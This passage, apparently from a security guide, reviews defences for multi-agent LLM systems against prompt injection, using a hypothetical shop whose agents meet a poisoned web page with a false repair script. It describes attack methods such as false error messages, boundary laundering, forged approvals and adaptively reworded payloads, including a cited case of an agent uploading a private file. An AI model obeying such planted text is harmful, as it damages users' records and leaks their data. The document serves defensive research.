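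Malicious instructions also reach agents through the tools that developers install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study in which the firm Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or *tool poisoning* (instructions hidden in a tool's description). Of the flagged *skills* (packaged instructions for agents), 26% did. The share among all components must be lower, because these percentages cover only the flagged ones.

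Neither study's count would include the page in the shop's example. Google's team looked for text written to instruct an AI system, and the false repair step is only bad advice about old till files. To find such pages, researchers would have to check whether each page's technical claims were true, which is much harder than searching for suspicious phrases.

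## Do checks on the messages between agents work?

A developer can add checks to the text that passes between the shop's three agents without changing the agents, their tools or their connections. These checks stop many known attacks, but most of the checks look for signs that the false repair step doesn't have.

The table compares six such checks against the three carriers described earlier: an instruction, a false status or error message, and an artefact such as a script or package name. The entries are judgements based on how each check works and on the assumption that, as in the shop, a genuine agent passes the payload on.

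| Check | What it inspects | Could it catch an instruction? | A false error message? | An artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in a prompt | Nothing; it asks the model to be careful | Sometimes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Classifier or sanitiser | Wording | Often, if the wording is familiar | Sometimes | Seldom |
| Format validation | Fields, data types and length | If no field takes free text | If a program sets the status | Not if a field takes code or package names |
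| Signature | Who sent the message, and whether anyone altered it | No | No | No |
| Provenance record | Where the text came from | If someone acts on the source | If someone acts on the source | If someone acts on the source |
| Monitoring | Who sends what to whom, and in what order | If it changes the route | If it changes the route | Not on a normal route |

### Four defences in one system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several of these checks together. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, with an orchestrator and separate agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. They tried 14 types of attack, with 50 payloads for each type, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024. For each type, they reported the highest success rate among the three models.

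When the only defence was warnings in the prompts, attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time. Adding four defences together reduced this to 4.2%. The first attaches a signature and a provenance record to every message. The second sanitises messages at each agent's boundary by checking their format and length and looking for instructions. The third limits each agent to the tools its role requires, which is not a check on messages. The fourth monitors messages for unusual patterns.

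The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. "Cascading" attacks manipulate how the orchestrator assigns work, combines results or decides when to stop.

| Defence | User's input (3 types) | Tool results (4 types) | Messages between agents (4 types) | Cascading (3 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 |
| Plus signing | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 |
| Plus sanitiser | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 |
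| Plus privilege limits | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 |
| Plus monitoring | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The paper reports a total of 4.2% for the bottom row, but the row's average, weighted by the number of attack types, is about 3.2%. The same calculation on the top row gives about 31%, which matches the paper. The discrepancy is small, and the defences look better with the lower figure.

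The attack on the shop begins in a tool result, the fetched page. Signing had no effect on attacks of this kind, and monitoring reduced them only from 43% to 38%. The sanitiser provided most of the protection against them, but it made no difference to attacks in the messages between agents, even though it checked every message that entered or left an agent. The privilege limits wouldn't protect the sales records either, because running scripts is part of the coder's role.

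Paul and Nandy refined their payloads to get past the prompt warnings, then kept them fixed. They did not adapt the payloads to the signatures, the sanitiser or the monitor, so the 4.2% comes from attacks prepared for a weaker system. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts may do better.

### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence to add is a change to the prompt. A developer can tell the agent not to follow instructions in web pages, mark untrusted text with special characters (*spotlighting*), or repeat the user's request after that text. A *classifier* is a separate, usually small model that labels text as malicious so that a program can remove it. A *sanitiser* can be a language model that rewrites the text without the parts it flags as suspicious.

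In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared these defences on single GPT-4o agents. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks in which some tool results contain injected instructions. The wording of the attacks was fixed.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Marking untrusted text | 41.7% | 71.7% |
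| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 85.5% |
| Classifier | 8.0% | 41.5% |
| Sanitiser | 0.0% | 74.1% |

The sanitiser's failure rate rose from 0 to 30% when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it in three stages on AgentDojo's messaging tasks. They started with a fixed attack, then disguised the payloads as routine information, and finally had a language model revise the payload over ten rounds using feedback from the defence. PromptArmor, another defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections, failed 75.5% of the time.

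Classifiers have the same problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier PIGuard with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but 28.0% got through after an attacking model revised them for six rounds, using only feedback on whether each version had worked. Filters did worst when the user let the content determine the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. In those tasks, PIGuard let through 54.2% of the revised attacks, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Ma and colleagues explain that when the content determines the action, the payload can be written as ordinary data, with nothing that looks like an instruction.

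The shop is close to the vulnerable end of this scale. The owner says what result she wants, but the steps come from whatever the researcher finds. A filter on the fetched page might catch a command addressed to AI systems, but it could catch the repair step only if it had information showing that the till's files have no index to repair.

Filtering is even harder between the orchestrator and the coder, because the brief is supposed to contain instructions. A filter can't reject text just because it tells the coder to do something. It would have to distinguish good instructions from bad ones, with even less information than the orchestrator had.

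Prompt warnings also do badly against attackers who adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and against repeating the user's request. An automated search for better wording raised this above 95% for both. One successful approach, which the false index repair also uses, was to present the malicious step as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the agent of the task doesn't help against this, because the malicious step appears to be part of the task.

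### Fixed formats

Format validation checks a message against a list of permitted fields and data types. The shop's developer could require the researcher to return only the field order and the date format, each from a fixed set of values, and reject anything else. The message would then have no field that could carry the repair step. In LangManus, the planner added fields that the format didn't include, so a strict check would have rejected the plan.

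This check doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the payload doesn't defeat it. A program can also fill in some fields. If the fetching tool records whether the page loaded, a notice in the page's text can't change that value. The researcher could still repeat the notice in a free-text field.

The fields are hard to choose in advance. Nobody in the shop knows how the old format works, so the developer can't list every fact the coder may need. A field for "other notes" would make the system more useful but would also let the repair step through. A field for code samples would let the script through, since a destructive script can be valid code. Paul and Nandy tested format validation only as part of their sanitiser, so their figures don't show how much it contributed.

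### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver check which agent sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. But *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that a lying agent can sign its own false messages with its own key. In the shop, the researcher's poisoned report would therefore pass both checks.

This makes Paul and Nandy's best result hard to explain. They report that signing reduced the success rate of attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%, because injected text can't forge a signature. Yet their attacker controls only content that agents read, so the poisoned messages should come from genuine agents and carry genuine signatures. In *response poisoning*, one of the four attack types, the payload is in a compromised agent's own output, and these attacks succeeded 36% of the time before the defences. If signing had left that rate unchanged and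 stopped the other three types completely, the average across all four would still have been 9%.

The paper has a second inconsistency. According to the paper, signing prevented three of the four types of attack. The fourth, in which an agent sends so much text that it crowds out the receiver's instructions, succeeded 28% of the time. Even if the other three never succeeded, the average would be 7%. Perhaps the test messages came from outside the agents and had no valid signature. The result would then apply to an attack by an intruder on the network, but not to one that starts with a malicious web page.

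A signature also applies to a message as a whole and doesn't authenticate the quoted text that the model reads inside it. If the attacker's page includes a made-up approval from the owner and the researcher agent quotes it, the orchestrator receives a validly signed report containing a forged approval. In the protected version of Lazer and colleagues' forged-approval test, a program prevented this by checking a separate approval record.

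Knowing who sent a message may not improve the orchestrator's judgement either. In tests by Mao and colleagues, confirming senders' identities increased harm, while hiding them helped somewhat.

### What provenance would have to record

A provenance record could give the orchestrator information that a signature doesn't, if the record goes back far enough. In Paul and Nandy's system, the record lists the agent that sent the message, the task that produced it and the earlier contributors. For the coder's brief, such a record might list only the orchestrator and the researcher, both expected contributors. To be useful, it would also have to show that the repair step and the script came only from a particular web page.

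A researcher agent can't be relied on to record its own tool calls, because it may be compromised or mistaken. Ghosh proposes that agents send their tool calls through a separate service, which records them in a log that agents can't edit. When an agent makes a claim to another agent, it attaches the relevant log entries. The receiver marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the sender's own report as proof.

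Ghosh tested this on 712 false claims, such as reports that tests had passed or that a person had approved a refund. The system accepted 10 of them, while models of six existing agent protocols accepted between 504 and 712. Each of the 10 claims the system accepted cited a real event that a later event had invalidated, such as a successful test of code that somebody then changed. The system's developer also wrote the benchmark, so an independent test could be less favourable.

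In the shop, the log could prove that the researcher fetched the attacker's page at a certain time, but not that old till files need an index repair, because that is a claim about a file format and the log only records events.

The record also has to remain usable after an agent rewrites the content. According to *AGATE* (2026), checks that trace content by comparing it with its source have difficulty when an agent changes the values it passes on or has a legitimate reason to reuse outside content. Both happen in the shop, where the orchestrator rewords the report and the coder is supposed to use the page's information about dates.

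One solution is to track what each agent has received instead of comparing texts. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) do this in the software that carries tool calls. The software labels certain tool results, and anything that depends on them, as untrusted. It also keeps its own history, because a compromised agent could otherwise present a valid label that belongs to a harmless value. It blocks sensitive actions when the history includes untrusted content.

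In a test with 24 payloads, this approach blocked every attack, while a keyword scanner missed 62.5%. But agents completed only 67% of their legitimate tasks. Adding an audited procedure for releasing blocked content raised that to 100%.

If the shop applied this rule to web pages, everything the researcher found would be untrusted, including the correct date format, and the coder couldn't start until someone released the findings. The record would at least show that person that the script comes from a single page, at an address nobody in the shop knows. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) automates part of such a decision. It flags sensitive actions that use a value from an untrusted source the user never mentioned, and asks a language model to judge only 3.1% of actions. But the shop's owner didn't mention any source, so a legitimate conversion method could look just as suspicious as the attacker's script.

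### Watching who talks to whom

*Anomaly detection* compares the agents' behaviour with what the developer expects. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a system as a graph, with agents and tools as points and messages and tool calls as the lines between them. A monitoring agent checks whether each agent stays within its role, whether each message contains signs of an attack, and whether a sequence of steps matches a known attack path.

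The demonstration used Magentic-One and an email assistant modelled on a CrewAI example. In the Magentic-One test, the user asked the system to open a file. The file contained a false message that access had failed and that the file could only be read by running it as a program. The orchestrator passed this on to the code-running agent, whose script uploaded a private file to an outside server. The shop attack used the same kind of false error message, but on a web page. The monitor traced the Magentic-One attack from the user's request to the upload.

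The shop's attack would be harder to spot by its path, because text also passes from a web page through the researcher and the orchestrator to the coder's shell in a normal run. This was a problem for He and colleagues with the email assistant, where attacks took the same route as legitimate work, so their monitor had to rely on models that judge the contents of messages. Those models have the same weaknesses as filters. A monitor is more likely to catch Malla and Siby's Telephone Loop, in which the agents pass a task in circles.

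The paper describes attacks that the monitor detected in two case studies, but gives no detection or false-alarm rates. He et al. acknowledge that the results depend on the quality of the rules, and that an attacker might mislead the monitor, which is itself a language model.

Checks can also come too late. *SAIGuard* (2026) notes that monitors which wait for an agent's output may respond only after irreversible damage, and proposes simulating a message's effects before the agents act on it. *MAADBench* (2026) finds that when a failure spreads, its first step is slightly harder to detect than an isolated failure, but detection improves by up to 12 percentage points for the middle steps. That may leave time to intervene in a long chain, but the attack in the shop has only two hand-offs before the script runs.

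### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against fixed payloads makes it look better than it is, because a real attacker can change the wording until something works. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get past a model's safety rules, with attacks that were adapted to each defence. They used automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time in the new tests. The attackers had generous computing budgets because the study aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

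Newer models resist prompt injection better, but not completely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested current models against 16 cooperating agents in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts in each. An attack succeeded if the model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66 scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 10. Three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, resisted in only one each. The attacker's ability also mattered. Over the first 150 attempts, Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios when Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, but in 87% when another copy of Argon did.

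The main tests ran with external filters off, so they measure the models' own resistance. In a smaller test with Google's filters on, Kurakin and colleagues successfully attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. It is unclear how much of the resistance came from the filters.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it much more successful. *SIEVE* (2025) reports that attacks on its own defence succeeded 5.94% of the time, rising to 7.5% after a model that knew all the defence's rules rewrote the attacks. However, the model got only one attempt at each rewrite. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence that restricts tool calls instead of judging wording did no worse against an adaptive attack (2.6% of attacks succeeded) than against a fixed one (4.2%). But agents with this defence completed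 far fewer tasks in two of the test applications and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

The shop's attacker gets less feedback than most of these attackers, because he may not find out if his script overwrites someone's records. But he can build a similar crew with a public framework and a commercial model, and practise on it before he publishes the page.

### Delay and false alarms

Signing takes very little time. Paul and Nandy measured 3 milliseconds per signature and 12 milliseconds for each pass through their sanitiser. For a run with 15 messages, together these added 225 milliseconds to the usual 4.8 seconds. Ghosh's system takes about a millisecond to verify a message, but the evidence makes a typical message 2 to 12 kilobytes long. Sanitisers that rewrite text with a full language model are slower. The one in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests made the models write 2.67 times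 as much text, although it roughly halved the amount they had to read.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than delay. Paul and Nandy's classifier wrongly flagged 2.3% of legitimate content. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a normal run in the shop, with about four messages, has about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm, and a run with 15 messages has about a 30% chance.

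A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the agents can still do their work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recorded no false alarms for their sanitiser, yet the share of tasks that agents completed when there was no attack fell by nine percentage points. They examined nine tasks that repeatedly got worse, and attributed two to the sanitiser removing necessary text and seven to the agent's own mistakes. Losses were larger in Ma and colleagues' tests of classifiers, two of which reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, partly because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. A genuine guide to converting old till files would also contain many commands to run, so a filter strict enough to remove the attacker's script might remove the real conversion method too.

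## Can the system be designed so that web content cannot direct the coder?

A developer can stop web content from choosing the coder's actions if the task needs only simple values from the web, such as a date format. The shop's conversion mostly fits this description. The restriction makes the crew less flexible, and a false value can still spoil the result.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger an action that could do harm. Unlike a message filter, a system built this way doesn't need to recognise an attack.

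Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on today's kind of language model, so they recommend restricting each agent to a particular job. In their strictest design, an agent only picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees the results. A coder built this way could choose among existing conversion programs, and no web page could make it do anything else. But the owner needs the crew because the shop doesn't have a working conversion program.

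### Why taking away the researcher's shell is not enough

The shop already separates reading from acting by giving the researcher no shell. This fails because the researcher's report ends up in the coder's instructions.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated this failure in a system whose agents were each well protected by CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees what the agent's tools return. One agent could read a database of job applicants, another could send messages, and an orchestrator connected them. All three ran on GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction, planted by the researchers, to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

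The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as without the attack. But the orchestrator's plan inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term *boundary laundering* for cases where text that one agent handles as untrusted data reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction. The same thing happens in the shop when the orchestrator turns the researcher's report into a brief.

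They also prove that the problem is general. Their proof covers any hierarchy of two or more agents in which some tool returns untrusted data, and it assumes that an agent can pass any tool's result to any other tool or agent. In every such hierarchy, there is at least one user request for which the untrusted data shapes a later agent's plan, even if every agent is secure by itself. Much of this follows directly from the assumption, and it doesn't mean that every request is dangerous. The owner's request is dangerous, though, because she wants the research to guide the conversion.

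### A plan made before the researcher opens a page

The simplest structural defence is to decide what to do before reading anything untrusted. In a *plan-then-execute* system, a model lists actions based only on the user's request, and a program then carries them out. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) stresses that the plan must stay unchanged during execution.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan has two steps: read the calendar, then send an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third step, but it can change the text of the email.

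For the shop, the plan might be to research the format, write a converter and run it. The attacker's false error message would then fail, because the plan has no step for running a viewer. The repair script could still succeed, because the coder can include it in the converter without adding a step. A fixed plan controls which tools the agents use, which is weak protection when the tool is a shell that can do almost anything. The shop also could not do more research after a failed conversion unless the plan already included that step.

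A *permitted graph of agent calls* is less rigid. It lists in advance which agent may call which, and a program rejects every other call. Jha and co-authors propose such a defence, called ControlValve. For a request to summarise a web page, the graph would leave out the code-execution agent, and this would stop the attack that Trail of Bits demonstrated. It would protect the shop less, because the attack there uses the same calls as a normal run. A stricter rule could allow the coder to start only after the researcher has returned a complete report. That would block the false viewer, but it would also stop the orchestrator from asking the coder to inspect a few records before the research begins.

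### A planner that never sees the page

The *dual LLM* pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can refer to the answer by that name without seeing it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this pattern. The planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an interpreter runs that program and calls the tools. It also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the developer's policies and allows or denies the call. Text from a web page can change a value in the program but can't add a line of code.

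According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an injection can't add a tool call in such a system, but it can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. Records of origin can also miss some leaks. For example, if the program takes one path when a secret value is 1 and another when it isn't, anyone who sees which path it took learns whether the value is 1.

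Peters-Gill and colleagues extend CaMeL to several agents by splitting every request from one agent to another into a message, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of named variables, whose contents the planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output. The shop's orchestrator could tell the coder to convert the records using the variable "field order", but it couldn't paste the researcher's report into the message.

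This design, multi-CaMeL, was tested on a version of AgentDojo modified to divide the tools among specialised agents. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded in each setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
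| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 12.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all of these attacks. The success rate was 0.2%, compared with 0.0% for multi-CaMeL, a difference of about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of which worked by boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks weren't designed to exploit that weakness, so attacks that were would probably succeed more often. The best argument for multi-CaMeL is therefore the rule its interpreter enforces, rather than this small difference. The interpreter can still miss a dependency that arises only from which path the program takes.

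The protection makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 for those two. Most failures occurred because an agent discovered only partway through the task that it needed another step. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned something similar, and the plan still ran. The shop's researcher might likewise return the documentation for a later model of till.

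Reports differ widely on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But in *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it with GPT-4o-mini, and it completed 29.97% of tasks, compared with 63.54% without protection. The model probably explains much of the difference, because the planner has to write a correct program before it sees any data, and small models are worse at that. Performance also depends on preparation. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the output format of every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

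CaMeL's separation of plans from values would not fully protect the shop. If the coder's plan includes a step that runs whatever script a variable contains, the attacker's script would run without any change to the plan, because the shell executes the value as commands. To prevent this, the developer needs a policy that stops the shell from running scripts from the web.

### A reader that returns only typed fields

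Another way to keep scripts away from the shell is to use a report format that cannot hold them. A quarantined model reads the page and fills in a form with fixed fields, like the message format described earlier.

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice.

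*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks answers by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from *n* options carries log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. Suppose each record in the shop's files has eight fields, which could be in any order, and the till used one of six date formats. There are 8! × 6 = 241,920 possible reports, so a report carries just under 18 bits. The attacker can make the reader return any of these reports, but none of them is a script.

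For coding agents that use outside software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing the agent only a formal description of the available functions, for example with names limited to 30 characters. They accept that this makes the agent less useful, because it can't read explanations or sample code.

### Labels that follow the text

A developer may later add a free-text field to the form by mistake, and web text could get through it. *Information-flow control* can catch this text. Each piece of data carries labels, and a program checks them before a tool runs.

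Costa and colleagues built FIDES, a system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind, so one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. Similarly, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

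A simple version of this would stop most agents from using any sensitive tool after reading one web page, because their whole context would become untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables that the planner can't see. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that CaMeL and FIDES both use this approach. But the FIDES planner still sees trusted results as they arrive and can change its plan in response. It can also ask a model that has no tools a question about the hidden text, and a policy can accept the answer if the answer's type carries little enough information.

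The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The completion rates are plain averages across four simulated applications, without attacks.

| Planner | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 152 | 84.3% |
| Labels and blocking only | 0 | 41.9% |
| Hidden variables only | 21 | 60.6% |
| FIDES with both | 0 | 50.0% |

Blocking stopped every injection, and hiding the untrusted text recovered some of the lost usefulness. Without blocking, the planner could still open the variables holding that text and follow instructions in it. Usefulness fell least in the office application, from 75.0% to 59.0%, and most in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. FIDES completed more of the travel tasks with a stronger model, 68% with OpenAI's o1 compared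 with 41% with GPT-4o.

Two choices by Costa and colleagues limit what the zeros show. They labelled as untrusted every field that an attack in the benchmark used, whereas a real developer has to guess where attacks will come from. They also left out attacks that only altered text, without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. A false fact about a till format would therefore not have been counted.

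### Labels in Microsoft Agent Framework

At least one mainstream framework now offers this design. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor to AutoGen, includes FIDES from version 1.3.0. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to turn it on. According to Microsoft's documentation, it works only in Python so far.

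In Microsoft's example, an agent sorts problem reports that the public posts on GitHub. The tool that fetches a report labels it untrusted, and the tool that writes files cannot run in an untrusted context. Even if the model follows an instruction in a report and tries to change a file, the framework blocks the change. By default, the framework also hides the report from the main model and has a model without tools summarise it.

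If the shop's developer protected the shell with these labels, the labels would block honest findings as well as the repair script, as those in Yocam and colleagues' system would. The typed form alone doesn't solve this. In the FIDES paper, a policy can accept short answers from the quarantined model, but Microsoft's version labels all of that model's answers untrusted. The developer would therefore have to write a tool that checks each value against the permitted list and labels its own output trusted.

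The framework's default label and its behaviour with several agents need testing. The announcement warns that the framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted, but the documentation gives untrusted as the default, so it is safer to label every tool explicitly. Microsoft's example has only one agent. In the shop, the label on the researcher's findings has to survive the hand-offs to the orchestrator and the coder, or boundary laundering will defeat it.

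### Separate memory for each subtask

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, limits how long untrusted text stays in an agent's context. Before each tool call, the main agent specifies which fields to return. A worker agent reads the tool's raw output and fills in those fields. AgentSys then discards the worker and its context.

Wen and colleagues argue that attacks succeed partly because injected text stays in the context and influences every later decision. In unprotected agents performing four-step tasks, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they arrived at the first step, 15.4% at the second and 5.9% at the third.

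A worker may need to use further tools. Before it calls one that could change something, such as by sending an email, another model compares the proposed call with the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text. If it rejects the call, the system removes passages that look like instructions and lets the worker try again a limited number of times.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced successful attacks from 30.66% to 0.78% and completed slightly more tasks than the unprotected agent (64.36% against 63.54%). With isolation but not the additional checks, 2.19% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 56.10% of tasks. Isolation therefore provided most of the security, while the checks mainly helped agents finish their work.

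AgentSys reduced usefulness less than CaMeL or FIDES did in these tests, but its guarantee is weaker. The detailed design requires only that returned values be valid JSON, although the paper's summary describes them as "schema-validated". Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still contain the attacker's words. The check also doesn't cover the main agent's own tool calls. If the shop's orchestrator requested a text field, the repair step could still reach the coder.

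### Containing the coder

Containment limits the damage if the attacker's script reaches the shell anyway. Microsoft's rule of thumb is to assume that an attacker can get an agent to do anything it could do for a user. Under that assumption, making the coder unable to delete the original records is safer than trusting it not to delete them.

The shop's developer could run the coder's commands in a temporary container with a read-only copy of the records and an empty folder for the spreadsheets. The container would have no network connection and no passwords or access tokens. A script that tried to overwrite the records or send them to an outsider would then fail. The program that calls the language model can stay outside the container, since only the commands need confining.

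Narrower tools also help. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that `find`, a standard command for locating files, can run programs on the files it finds, so an agent that only needs to search should get a tool without that ability.

The spreadsheets still have to leave the container, and a malicious script could put formulas in them that run when the owner opens them on her own computer. A separate program should therefore copy out only plain numbers, dates and text. Without a network connection, the coder can't install packages during the run, so the developer has to provide any it needs beforehand.

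### What a human reviewer can catch

A person can approve each sensitive action, but they can judge it only by the information they see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that frequent requests are a burden and that tired reviewers approve unsafe actions. An attacker can also avoid the action that needs approval. For example, a hijacked coding agent could write code that requires a malicious package and leave the user to install it when the program fails.

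The owner might see a request to approve "repair the index and convert 3,000 files". That description passed through the same agents as the attack, and it looks like the work she asked for. The full script would be better evidence, but only if she can read code.

FIDES can ask for approval instead of blocking a call, and the request shows the tool and the label that caused the problem. Microsoft describes these approvals as coarse. In the shop, every run that used the researcher's findings would trigger the same request, whether or not the page was malicious, and the owner would soon get into the habit of approving it.

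She could make a better decision if the repair were first tried on copies of the files and an ordinary program measured the results. She wouldn't need to know code to understand a notice that 3,000 files contained data before the repair and none did afterward, and no agent would have written that notice.

### Rebuilding the shop's crew

The developer can now rebuild the crew in five steps. The table is a judgement based on how each design works, because nobody appears to have tested this combination. Each row applies with the changes above it still in place.

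| Change | What it blocks | What still gets through | What the shop loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the order of work before the research starts | The false error message that asks for a viewer | Instructions, scripts and package names in the report | Unplanned rounds of research |
| 2. Let a reader without tools fill in fixed fields | Instructions, scripts and package names | A false value in a field | Explanations, sample code and facts that have no field |
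| 3. Label web text and make the shell refuse it | Page text that bypasses the fields because of a design mistake | A false value that passes the check | Free-text notes, even helpful ones |
| 4. Confine the coder's commands | Damage to the original records and theft of data | False values and harmful spreadsheet content | Installing packages during a run |
| 5. Copy out plain values and compare them with other records | Active spreadsheet content and some false values | Errors that the comparison misses | A fully automatic conversion |

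The second change is the most effective at keeping the attacker's text from the coder. The fetching tool passes each page straight to the reader, which returns the field order and the date format, so the orchestrator no longer receives a report it could paste into a brief.

The third change is a safeguard in case someone later adds a free-text field to the form. The shell would reject any command that depended on that text.

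The fourth change matters even if the first three work, because the coder can make mistakes without an attacker. A badly written converter could overwrite the originals just as thoroughly as the repair script. The changes also remove much of what made the crew attractive to the shop, because it can no longer handle a format whose documentation contains something the developer didn't expect.

### When the coder needs code from the web

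Suppose the till compressed its records with the manufacturer's own method, and the only program that can unpack them is on a hobbyist's website. Fixed fields can't carry that program, and a rule against running web text would block it even though the task requires it. The coder could learn how to use the program from a formal description of its functions, but the shop would still have to run the program.

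The safest remaining option is to run the program where it can do little harm. The developer puts it in a separate container that has no network access and holds only a copy of the compressed files. If the container can't start, the run must stop. CrewAI's code tool once fell back to a weaker sandbox instead. A second, ordinary program then reads the unpacked records and accepts only rows with the expected columns and data types. The coder works with those rows and never receives the first program's code or messages.

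The attacker's code can now determine what the rows contain, but it can't touch the originals, contact anyone or give the coder instructions. The owner could also pay a programmer to review the code. The approval should apply only to the exact version the programmer read, because the website may offer a different one the next day.

### A false fact of the right type

The attacker can also lie about the format instead of using a script. Suppose that each record contains the price before a discount followed by the price after it, and his page states the reverse order. Both fields hold ordinary amounts of money, so the reader's form is valid. The checking tool accepts the order because it is a permitted one, and the labels then allow the converter to run. The container works as intended, but the owner receives a complete set of spreadsheets in which ten years of takings are wrong.

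Some false facts get noticed because they cause an error. If the page claimed that the till stored the month before the day, a sale on 3 April would become one on 4 March, but the conversion would fail for a sale on the 25th because there is no twenty-fifth month. The reversed prices are harder to notice. A program could flag discounted prices that are higher than the full ones, but only if the developer thought to check for that.

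A second web page would help only if it didn't copy the first and the attacker didn't control it too. The owner can get better evidence by comparing one month's total with her shop's accounts, or a few sales with old paper receipts, which the attacker can't alter. If the figures don't match, the original records are still intact, so the coder can convert them again with the fields in the right order.
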